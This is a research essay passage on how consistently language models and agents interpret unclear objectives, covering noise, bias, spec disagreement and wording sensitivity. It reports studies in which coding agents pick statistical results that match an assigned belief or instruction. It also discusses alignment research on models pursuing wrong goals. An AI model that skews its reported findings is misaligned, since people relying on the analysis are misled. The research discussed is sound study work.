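Neither GPT-5 nor Opus split its advice between the two views of contract, although respected scholars hold both. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases like this, where a model settles on one of several legitimate interpretations of a term and bypasses the discussion through which people usually work out what such terms mean. In one of their examples, a student asked a Khan Academy chatbot, speaking as the hero of *The Great Gatsby*, about the green light at the end of Daisy's dock. The chatbot gave the light a single meaning, Gatsby's yearning for the past and his hope of reuniting with Daisy, whereas a teacher might have left the symbol open.

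Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people settle ambiguities all the time, but they see three differences when a model does it. Many people use the same model, so any tendency it has to interpret a term one way affects many of them. Users often take a model's answer as final, whereas they might argue with a colleague's. And institutions, unlike models, usually interpret a term through a recognizable procedure, with reasons and named authors, so others can challenge or appeal the interpretation.

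The first of these differences comes close to premise 4 but doesn't establish it, because a model that chooses one interpretation in each answer could choose a different one in the next. The refund agent has to pay or refuse unless it can pass the request to a human, so it settles on one reading of "unfairly" each time it acts. If it chose that reading by tossing a coin, its readings would vary over a thousand decisions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a conceptual argument with examples and do not measure how often a model resolves the same term the same way.

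They do describe one way a single choice can spread, which they call interpretive lock-in. People reuse a model's output, and its first interpretation becomes the default for later work. A company might save the refund agent's first hundred verdicts and give them to every later instance as examples. The later instances would then tend to follow the first few hospital cases, even if chance had decided them.

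### One specification, several readings

A company that wants a particular reading can describe it in more detail. AI developers do this for their own models in model specifications, which are long documents that set out general principles and specific rules for how the models should behave. Developers use these documents in training. If the text were enough to fix a reading, models trained on the same specification should agree.

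In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. A model can follow the instruction or protect the business from a promise that nobody can guarantee. Twelve models answered each request, and Claude 4 Opus scored every answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value.

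The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of these scores and counted 1.5 or more as high. If half the models scored 1 and the other half scored 4, the standard deviation would be 1.5. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement among the models.

Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI, which trained them all to comply with one specification, but the researchers found high disagreement among these five on 26,295 requests, after thinning out similar ones. They checked the answers to 1,000 of these requests against the specification's published text. All five models' answers complied with it on only 17.9% of the requests, compared with 76.1% in a random sample from the whole pool.

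The check itself ran into the same difficulty. Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the full specification and judged whether an answer complied with it. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and a statistic called Fleiss's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.42, which implies a *P*ₑ of about 0.48 when *P* is 0.70. The three evaluators' agreement was therefore a little less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Much of the remaining disagreement came from different interpretations of the specification's principles, although all three evaluators were given the same text.

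This suggests that how an objective is read depends on the model as well as the text. However, the measure uses only one answer from each model, and a model might answer differently a second time. Chance can't explain the broader patterns, such as the Claude models' consistent preference for ethical responsibility or the OpenAI models' and Grok's for efficiency. But those patterns are differences between developers, and are weaker evidence of differences among five models from the same developer. The contract experiment supports the conclusion more firmly, because the 96-point gap between GPT-5 and Opus on the same question is far too large to be due to sampling chance.

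Rewriting "unfairly" as a page of rules may not keep the agent's reading the same when the refund company changes models. Differences between models also limit how far a mistaken reading can spread. If competing shops use different models, the hospital customer might get a refund from one and not from another, even if their instructions are identical.

### Questions with a right answer

The most impressive consistency in these experiments is on choice-of-law questions, which have correct answers. Agreement on such questions is weak evidence of a shared interpretation, because competence alone would produce it. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can apply a legal test without distraction, but not what it would do with a test that leaves the answer open.

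The "most significant relationship" standard only partly fills this gap. Its wording is vague, but the researchers built a case with a correct result so that they could count errors. The case is therefore more like the refund request about the forbidden fee than the request from the hospital customer.

The evidence is more mixed on efficient breach, where no answer is generally accepted as correct. GPT-5 and Opus each gave the same answer almost every time, but Gemini did not. Premise 4 may therefore hold for some models on some ill-defined objectives and fail for others. All three models date from 2025, and a newer model's advice could be either more or less uniform.

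### From answers to actions

In all of these experiments, a researcher described the case to the model, but an agent usually has to find out the facts itself. The refund agent reads a complaint, decides which records to open, and perhaps asks the customer a question before it pays or refuses. Its decision depends on how it searches for facts as well as how it interprets "unfairly".

Suppose the agent always applies the broad reading when it knows that a customer was in hospital. Some customers mention their hospital stay only in an attached letter, and the agent opens attachments 80% of the time. It will refund about 80% of these customers and refuse the rest. If a researcher's questionnaire described the hospital stay in the prompt, the same agent would recommend a refund every time. The questionnaire would correctly identify the agent's reading but mispredict the outcome for about one in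 five of these customers.

An agent can also look more consistent in practice than in its questionnaire answers. The company's payment system might reject every refund on a late return, whatever the agent decides. No hospital customer would then get a refund, even if the agent's questionnaire answers were split evenly between the two readings.

A model's advice may also differ from its actions because advice leaves the decision to somebody else, as it did when the model recommended a breach in the contract experiment. An agent with access to the supplier's email could send the cancellation itself, but its developer may have trained it to ask for permission before taking a step it can't undo. Opus's 3.9% and GPT-5's 100% are rates of advice and don't measure how often either model would send that email.

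A manager can't close the gap by asking the agent to explain itself, either. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner said in his lecture that it isn't clear whether the reasons a model gives are "the motivations for their actual decisions". This problem isn't peculiar to machines, since the judges in the war-crimes experiment gave written reasons that left out the feature that had influenced them most. A better test would put the agent in a simulated shop with order records, attachments and a payment tool, give it many hospital customers, and count the refunds it issued.

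## Different answers to the same input

Suppose the company runs such a test by giving the agent the same hospital customer's message 100 times, with the same system prompt and order records, and the agent issues 60 refunds. The facts and wording were the same each time, so they can't explain why the agent refused the other 40 times. Variation in verdicts on identical input is called noise.

If the agent pays with probability *p* on a given input, the noise on that input is the variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 when *p* is 0.6. The chance that two runs disagree is twice that, 2*p*(1 − *p*), so a customer who sent the same message twice would get different answers 48% of the time.

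Testers estimate *p* by starting *n* runs, each with a new context, and counting the refunds, *k*. The estimate is *k*/*n*, and its standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). When *p* is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.22 with five runs, 0.09 with 30 and 0.05 with 100. Small tests can miss noise. An agent that pays 90% of the time has a 59% chance of paying in every run of a five-run test, which would make it look consistent.

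An agent's input includes everything its tools return, so testers also have to restore the shop to the same state before each run. Otherwise a refund from one run would appear in the order record in the next, and the agent would be deciding a different case.

### Noise among judges

People also give different answers to the same input. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein compare bias and noise to two teams of shooters. The biased team's shots all land below and to the left of the bullseye, while the noisy team's shots scatter all around it. In one study of criminal sentencing, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average in the same case.

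Part of that difference is level noise, meaning that some judges are harsher than others on average. Part is pattern noise, meaning that judges differ in which cases they treat harshly. A generally lenient judge may be severe when the victim was vulnerable, while a colleague is severe with repeat offenders. Both come from stable traits of each judge. Occasion noise is inconsistency in one judge's own decisions, for instance because she is tired or in a bad mood. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* describes a fingerprint analyst who calls a print a match on one day and inconclusive on another, though the print is the only evidence both times.

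Running the refund agent again on the same request measures only occasion noise. Suppose the company replaces 100 human clerks with 100 instances of one model. The clerks' level noise and pattern noise disappear because the instances share the same weights. But if the model is more lenient with customers who mention their children, all 100 instances are. That leniency would have counted as noise when only a few clerks showed it, but it is a bias when every instance does. Repeated runs on one request can't reveal this bias because they would all show the same leniency.

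Replacing clerks with a language model removes the differences between clerks but adds randomness from the model itself, so Sunstein's claim that algorithms eliminate noise is only partly true of language models.

### Error as bias and variance

An agent that applied one mistaken reading everywhere would make the same mistakes in every run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far language models' errors fit that description. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They split each model's error into two parts:

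Error = Bias² + Variance

Suppose the company meant the broad reading, so the right verdict on the hospital request is a refund. If a refund scores 1 and a refusal scores 0, the average squared error is 1 − *p*. This is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − *p*)², and the variance, *p*(1 − *p*). Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the error "error-incoherence".

| Chance of a refund | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
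|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 98% |

On a single yes-or-no request, error-incoherence is the agent's chance of giving the right verdict. Over many requests, it is the sum of the variances divided by the sum of the errors, and it shows whether the agent's mistakes fall on the same requests every time. Suppose two agents are each right half the time on a pair of requests. One always gets the first request right and the second wrong, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has a 50% chance of being right on each request, so its error-incoherence is 50%.

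For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version for models that spread their confidence over several answers:

E[CE(*y*, *f*)] = D(*y* ‖ *f̄*) + E[D(*f̄* ‖ *f*)]

Here *f* is the set of probabilities the model gives to the possible answers in one run, *y* puts all the probability on the correct answer, and *f̄* is an average of *f* over many runs. CE, the cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct answer less probability. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right-hand side is the bias, the distance from the correct answer to the model's average answer. The second is the variance, the typical distance from that average to a single run. The squared-error version and one that only counts correct and incorrect answers gave similar results.

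The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models (o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. They generally took at least 30 samples per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, each sample used a different random set of worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on those questions includes some sensitivity to the input as well as variation between answers to the same input.

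In every setting, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Model size had mixed effects. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, larger models' errors were slightly less consistent, though the data were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. In a blog post about the paper, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

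### Averaging several answers

If the runs are independent, the average of *E* answers has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*E* and the same bias as a single answer. Hägele and colleagues checked this by sampling 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging the probabilities in groups of up to 32 samples. The variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*.

Suppose the refund agent should always pay the hospital customer but does so only 70% of the time. A single run has an error of 0.30, with 0.09 from bias and 0.21 from variance. Averaging ten runs reduces the variance to 0.021 and the error to 0.111. Bias then accounts for about four fifths of the error. Averaging more runs would bring the error closer to 0.09 but never below it.

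Averaging therefore reduces noise but doesn't correct a mistaken reading. It is also harder to use when an agent acts. The company can average ten opinions about a refund before it pays anything, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent and try again. Hägele and colleagues expect other ways of correcting errors to help too. They suspect that such correction is why larger reasoning budgets, which let a model think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence in most of their models.

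### What the critics said

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, strongly criticized the paper. RobertM pointed out that error-incoherence is a share, so it doesn't measure the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 100% but would rarely be wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0. The table above shows the same problem, since the best agent has the highest error-incoherence. RobertM also argued that the abstract stressed the few results in which larger models were less consistent, although in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size.

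One of the paper's authors agreed with part of this in a reply in the comments. The author wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more exact. The author distinguished this from how few errors a model makes and from whether the errors within one transcript resemble each other, and also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment.

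Another commenter thought the finding about long reasoning was obvious. Models think for longer about hard questions and also make more inconsistent errors on them. Unless consistent errors grow just as fast, variance will make up a larger share of the total error. On this view, the result reflects how hard the questions are and shows little about the effect of long reasoning.

Hägele and colleagues partly answer this objection. For each question, they divided the samples into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. The two groups had similar average accuracy, but the longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence. The programming tasks showed the same pattern when the researchers counted actions instead. Differences in difficulty between questions therefore can't fully explain the pattern.

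This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency, though, because some answers may take longer to justify than others. In the refund case, an agent can reach a refusal in one step by comparing two dates. An agent that goes on to read the hospital letter and think about fairness could plausibly either grant or refuse the refund. The long runs would then disagree more than the short ones even if thinking for longer did not make the agent less consistent.

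Variation can also be deliberate. A commenter noted that in many games the best strategy is to randomize, so a perfect player would look inconsistent. A company might tell its agent to pick 5% of refund requests at random for a closer check. Two runs on the same request could then differ because the agent was following its instructions.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Bias is the distance from the right answer, so measuring it requires knowing the right answer. Hägele and colleagues therefore chose tasks with a correct option or a set of software tests. An unclear objective doesn't specify a right answer. If the refund agent pays the hospital customer in 30% of runs, we can't measure its bias without first deciding whether it should pay.

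| What the company meant | Right verdict | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow reading | Refuse | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Broad reading | Refund | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 30% |

The agent behaves identically in both rows. Most of its error is noise if the company meant the narrow reading, but bias if it meant the broad one. Only the variance is the same, because calculating it doesn't require knowing which reading the company meant. A manager can therefore measure how noisy an agent is before anyone decides what "unfairly" means, but can't tell until then whether its failures are mostly consistent or mostly random.

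The researchers removed the answer options from some of the safety questions. They then had no fixed answers to compare, so they converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far those lists spread. The spread grew with the length of the reasoning. Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample. Such variation is weaker evidence of changing decisions than a count of refunds would be, because two replies can discuss different things and still reach the same decision.

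Hägele and colleagues also discuss objectives that developers specify badly in training. They divide bias into two parts:

Bias = Bias_mesa + Bias_spec

Bias_mesa is how far the model's average behaviour departs from the objective it was trained on. Bias_spec is how far that objective departs from what the developers intended. The researchers believe Bias_spec was negligible in their tasks. They worry that it would come to dominate where training objectives are poor, because variance and Bias_mesa would both shrink toward zero as models improve.

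The paper's main finding seems to weaken premise 4 of the argument about courts and AI systems, since an agent whose errors are mostly noise isn't repeating one mistake. But if training settles an unclear objective the wrong way, the resulting error is a case of Bias_spec. If a developer accidentally trained the refund agent toward the narrow reading, a more capable version would refuse hospital customers more reliably. The worry about one mistaken reading would then grow as noise declined.

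### Repeated runs of agents

An agent may take dozens of steps where answering a question takes one, and each step can go differently from run to run. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 professional tasks from the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. The variance in scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so differences between runs made up about 22% of the total. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once and 12 of those in all five runs.

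The noise varied widely between tasks. The median task's score had a standard deviation of only 0.007 across runs, compared with 0.350 for the tasks that moved between passing, partial credit and failure. An average over all tasks can therefore hide large variation on some of them. The refund agent might be consistent on forbidden fees and changes of mind, which make up most of its work, but unpredictable on hospital cases, where the two readings disagree.

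Sediqin and colleagues also compared five models on 50 of the tasks, again with five runs each. Between 18% and 46% of the tasks changed category from run to run, depending on the model. Sonnet's figure was 46%, although in its earlier runs on all 87 tasks, with the same settings, only about 25% had changed category. The researchers point out that any conclusion about stability is also based on a sample.

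Newer models still give inconsistent results when they repeat a task. Sediqin and colleagues examined five public runs per task on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its earliest run but failed 21 of them in at least one other run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released over about two years and found that consistency had improved little, even though accuracy had risen substantially. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

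One of their two benchmarks simulates airline customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, 0 for one that succeeds half the time, and only 0.04 for one that succeeds in 60% of runs. Outcomes varied even though the researchers set the temperature to zero for every model that supported it.

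### Randomness, ambiguous instructions and changes of plan

These figures don't explain why an agent's runs differ. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested three possible causes on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so its results were mixed on roughly two fifths of the tasks.

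The researchers tested the effect of randomness by making the word choices of three open models deterministic. They set the temperature to zero and fixed the order of the computer's additions. Two of the models then solved more tasks in all three runs, but the share that the third, a Qwen model, solved in all three fell from 22% to 17%. All three models still succeeded more often in a single run than in all three runs. Small differences on the computer's screen can lead even a deterministic agent to act differently. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the desktop lowered the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved in every run from 61% to 56%.

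To test ambiguity, they rewrote the instructions so that each one stated what would count as success.

| Model | Success per run, original | All three runs, original | Success per run, clarified | All three runs, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 68.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 73.1% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 55.5% | 38.2% |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues conclude that ambiguous instructions make agents less reliable, partly because an agent may follow a different reasonable interpretation in each run. Their figures allow another explanation. If agents had mainly been switching between interpretations, clearer instructions should have narrowed the gap between success in one run and success in all three. The gap narrowed only from 12.2 points to 10.5 for GPT-5 and widened from 15.1 to 17.3 for Kimi, though it shrank more clearly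 for Claude, from 9.0 to 5.8. Some of the improvement probably came from tasks on which an agent had followed the same interpretation in every run and the grading program had rejected it. On those tasks, the clearer instruction corrected the kind of failure that premise 4 describes.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compares agents' actions instead of scores, so its results don't rely on a grader's interpretation. Yagubyan ran six older models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same request. The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order but filled in the details differently. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in those details was 0.72 for clear tasks and 0.52 for ambiguous ones such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow". Ambiguity had a larger effect than the choice of model.

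Much of this variation was harmless. Agents searched for "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another, and such differences in detail didn't predict failure, but differences in which tools they called, or in what order, did. How the refund agent phrases its search for an order makes no difference, but whether it calls the payment tool matters.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested the effect of changes of plan by giving agents a plan drawn from earlier runs of the same task. After two rounds, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three runs rose from 57.6% to 65.1%, and Kimi's rose from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's fell slightly. The method resembles precedent, because later runs benefit from earlier ones. But the researchers knew which earlier runs had succeeded, whereas a company that hasn't decided what "unfairly" means couldn't tell the agent which of its past refunds to imitate.

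### Easy questions for the newest models

Long tasks give an agent many chances to make mistakes, so some of this noise might come from difficulty alone. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

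The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated runs and variants, the average fell to about 86%. Repeated attempts alone would explain part of the fall, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four independent attempts all right only about 89% of the time. The 86% figure reflects both noise and sensitivity to small changes in the question.

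The researchers built the questions from ones that had already tripped up at least one model, so the result doesn't estimate how often these models fail in ordinary use either. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is reassuring about agents that mostly read text. "How many mugs" has a clear meaning, so a model that gives different answers to such a question is interpreting the task well enough but carrying it out unreliably.

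### One reading or two

When an objective is unclear, the same kind of inconsistency has at least two possible causes. The agent that paid the hospital customer in 60 of 100 runs may be careless, like the agent that skipped some attachments, and always apply the broad reading but open the letter about her hospital stay in only 60% of runs. Or it may be undecided, and always open the letter but apply the broad reading in 60% of runs and the narrow one in the rest. Premise 4 is true of the careless agent, which has one reading, and false of the undecided agent. Because both pay in 60% of runs, a manager who looked only at the verdicts could not tell them apart, even after another 10,000 runs.

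Repeating the same input sometimes reveals more when the verdict is an amount of money. Suppose a customer paid $100 for goods and the company also charged her a forbidden $15 fee. The correct refund is $15 under the narrow reading and $115 under the broad one. If the agent's refunds vary among amounts like $10, $50 and $90, it is probably making mistakes that neither reading explains. If they are all either $15 or $115, the agent could be undecided between the readings, but it could also be careless, because it will refund only the fee whenever it misses the letter.

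The manager can check the record of tool requests to see whether the agent opened the letter. She can also mention the hospital stay in the customer's message. Only the undecided agent should then still refuse in about 40% of runs.

A further test gives one instance requests from two hospital customers and checks whether it treats them consistently within a single transcript. If an undecided agent settles on a reading at the start and keeps to it, it will pay both customers 60% of the time and neither 40% of the time, but never only one. If a careless agent has an independent 60% chance of opening each letter, it will pay both 36% of the time, neither 16% of the time, and only one 48% of the time. The test is less decisive if the careless agent tends to open both letters or neither.

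Telling the two agents apart matters because they need different fixes. An instruction to open every attachment would fix the careless agent but not the undecided one. To fix that one, the company has to decide what it means by "unfairly".

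## Different answers to the same facts in different words

Suppose the company tests the agent with two letters about the same hospital stay. One says, "I was in hospital until day 30 and could not return the goods in time." The other says, "Your deadline passed while I lay in a hospital bed." Everything else in the context is identical. The agent gives a refund in 90 of 100 runs with the plain letter and in 20 of 100 with the reproachful one. Chance can't explain a gap this wide, and neither reading of "unfairly" makes a refund depend on how the customer words the letter.

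This is irrelevant sensitivity, a repeatable change in verdict caused by a feature that should not matter. It differs from noise because it consistently favors the plain letter, and would do so again in another 200 runs. It also differs from case-by-case judgment because nothing in the two letters justifies treating the customers differently.

In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models selected genes from a fixed set of results. Their selections were highly stable when the researchers repeated a prompt, but two closely similar prompts produced different selections. The paper adds that the two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the models may partly have been following different instructions. The same doubt applies to most experiments on wording, because counting verdicts can show that wording affects the answer but not whether the answer should have changed.

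### Who is at fault?

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each dilemma in eleven ways. Three were surface edits that removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added one, such as a remark about the weather. Two changed the point of view. One retold the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person". The other kept the first person but replaced the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?" The remaining six added a line meant to push the blame one way. Two reviewers checked 100 rewrites and found that all of them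 kept the central conflict intact.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original dilemma three times and used the most common verdict as a reference. They counted a flip when a single run on a rewritten dilemma gave a different verdict. Surface edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, and changes of point of view flipped 24.3%. The three runs on the original dilemmas disagreed in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model, so they conclude that the effect of surface edits is within the range of noise.

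That comparison makes the surface edits look less harmful than they are, because three runs are more likely to disagree with each other than a fourth run is to differ from their majority. Suppose only two verdicts are possible and the less likely one has probability *q*. Three runs then disagree with probability 3*q*(1 − *q*). A fourth run differs from the majority of the first three with probability *q*(1 − *q*)(1 + 4*q*(1 − *q*)), which is between one third and two thirds as large. The third column below applies that correction to the published figures.

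| Model | Three runs disagreed | Flips expected from noise alone | Flips after surface edits | Flips after change of point of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 1.3–2.6% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 2.1–4.1% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 3.3–6.5% | 7.6% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 4.5–8.9% | 8.2% | 27.0% |

On this estimate, surface edits had a small effect of their own on at least three of the four models. Some of the changes in verdict may have been reasonable. For example, one edit that flipped most of the models' verdicts removed the narrator's age, height and weight from a dispute about body image, details a reader could well think relevant.

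In every model, the effect of point of view was far too large to be noise. Verdicts shifted from blaming one party toward blaming everyone or no one.

Rewording changed verdicts most often in close cases. Across all the rewrites, 54% of the verdicts that no one was at fault flipped, compared with 8.9% of the verdicts against the other party. Verdicts were also more likely to flip on dilemmas where a model's answers already varied between runs. This is partly expected, because the same change in a model's scores shifts a nearly certain verdict less than an evenly balanced one, as in the contract experiment. Phrasing would therefore affect the refund agent's decisions on hospital stays more than its decisions on forbidden fees.

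### Does the narrator's voice carry information?

A change of point of view is irrelevant only if it gives the model no information about the case. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out whatever makes them look bad, so a careful reader may trust a first-person story less than a neutral report.

The narrator's attitude can be informative too. In one dilemma, a man upset his girlfriend by questioning her choice to drink caffeinated tea, which often gave her severe anxiety. He ended by asking whether he was in the wrong. One rewrite, meant to favor him, replaced that question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models switched to blaming him. The events were the same, but a man who sees nothing to reconsider after upsetting his partner has arguably revealed something about how he treated her. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that even rewrites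 meant to preserve content can subtly change how much intention or agency a story implies.

Credibility doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the point-of-view result, though. The rewrite that stayed in the first person flipped 21.3% of verdicts, not far below the 27.3% for the third-person version. Across the two rewrites, verdicts against the other party also became less common, as did verdicts against the narrator. If models were discounting self-serving stories, they should have believed the narrator more when a neutral voice told the story, and so blamed the other party more often.

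The first-person rewrite may have changed the question. In the paper's example, "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" becomes "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" ("AITA" is the forum's abbreviation of its own name). The two questions differ slightly, because someone can be at fault for an honest mistake without behaving badly. The researchers also report tailoring the evaluation prompt to each format. Some changes in verdict may therefore resemble those that would follow if the refund company replaced "treated unfairly" with "treated unlawfully". That edit would change the objective, so a different verdict would not necessarily be a mistake.

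Other experiments change the model's role in the scenario. *ABHBench* (2026) puts a model in the place of an android that may have to shoot, then shows it the same scenes as an outside observer. The models' decisions changed with the perspective. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), all eight models were harder to persuade as observers than when they played the person being persuaded. A shift in the same direction in eight models is unlikely to be noise, but deciding what to do is a different task from judging someone else's action. A manager who asks the refund agent "Should a company pay this customer?" may not learn what the agent does when it controls the payment tool.

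A tester can often settle whether a feature of the wording is relevant by supplying the fact it might hint at. Suppose a daughter writes to the company on her mother's behalf about the mother's hospital stay. Her account is second-hand, so an agent with no other evidence might reasonably treat it more cautiously than a letter from the patient. Once the agent has the hospital's discharge record, whether the letter says "I" or "my mother" adds no information about the stay. If that wording still changes the verdict, the agent is responding to something irrelevant.

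### The order and place of the instructions

A verdict that depends on where the instructions appear is harder to defend. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also drew a sample of 1,200 original and rewritten dilemmas and varied how they asked for a verdict. The model gave its verdict before its explanation, gave it afterward, or received the instructions in the system prompt instead of the user's message. None of these changes adds information about the dispute. Verdicts under two of these structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time, with a chance-corrected kappa of 0.55.

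This figure probably understates agreement on ordinary dilemmas. The researchers balanced the sample equally across four verdicts, so verdicts against the other party, which are the most stable, made up only a quarter of it, compared with more than half of the full collection. Some of the disagreement must also be noise.

On 100 unedited dilemmas, moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but 11% of Claude 3.7's. GPT-4.1 had been the most consistent of the four models when the researchers repeated the same prompt. A manager who chose a model for its consistency on repeated prompts could therefore end up with the one most sensitive to where she puts her instructions. Four models that reason at length before answering also changed their verdicts when the way of asking changed, in 19.4% of cases overall.

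The researchers also gave the models the dilemmas with no instructions. The share of verdicts against the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the replies gave no verdict. This changed the task, because nobody had asked the models to assign blame. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they let 24 models answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" instead of forcing a choice between two values. Depending on the model, 48% to 100% of the answers were then neutral. A forced choice can make a model look decisive about a question it would otherwise leave open. If the refund agent could pass hospital requests to a human, it might stop choosing between the readings.

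Newer models have replaced all those in the Reddit study, so its percentages don't estimate how often a current agent would change its verdict.

### One dataset, many analyses

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two newer agents, Claude Code (running on Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running on GPT-5.5), to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as unemployment benefits. The agents received international survey data and had to plan an analysis, write the code, estimate the effect and decide whether the results supported the hypothesis. Each agent did this 20 times under each of three prompts.

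Even under the ordinary prompt, the methods varied widely. Claude Code estimated 14 to 107 statistical models per run, and Codex 2 to 58. Claude Code's main analysis usually included both the number of immigrants in a country and their rate of arrival, while Codex's analyzed the two separately. The verdicts varied much less. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in two runs and Codex in three.

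A second prompt told the agent it was a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. A third told it to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

| Prompt | Claude Code: runs finding support | Codex: runs finding support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Assigned belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
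| Instruction to seek support | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the assigned belief changed the agents' methods but not their estimates or verdicts. Claude Code, for example, included more countries, while Codex added more controls for differences between countries and years. The evidence that the belief changed their methods is thin, because none of the individual changes was statistically detectable and ordinary variation between runs could have produced them. Twenty runs are also too few to rule out a moderate effect on the verdicts.

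A similar experiment, reported in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), did find such an effect. It used the same immigration question and gave Claude Code, running on the older Sonnet 4.6, either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration belief. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds, then chose one to report. The average gap between the two groups' reported effects was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The groups' results were nearly identical at first but diverged over the rounds, and the final choice widened the gap further. When both found a negative association in a simple analysis, an anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and adjusted for them.

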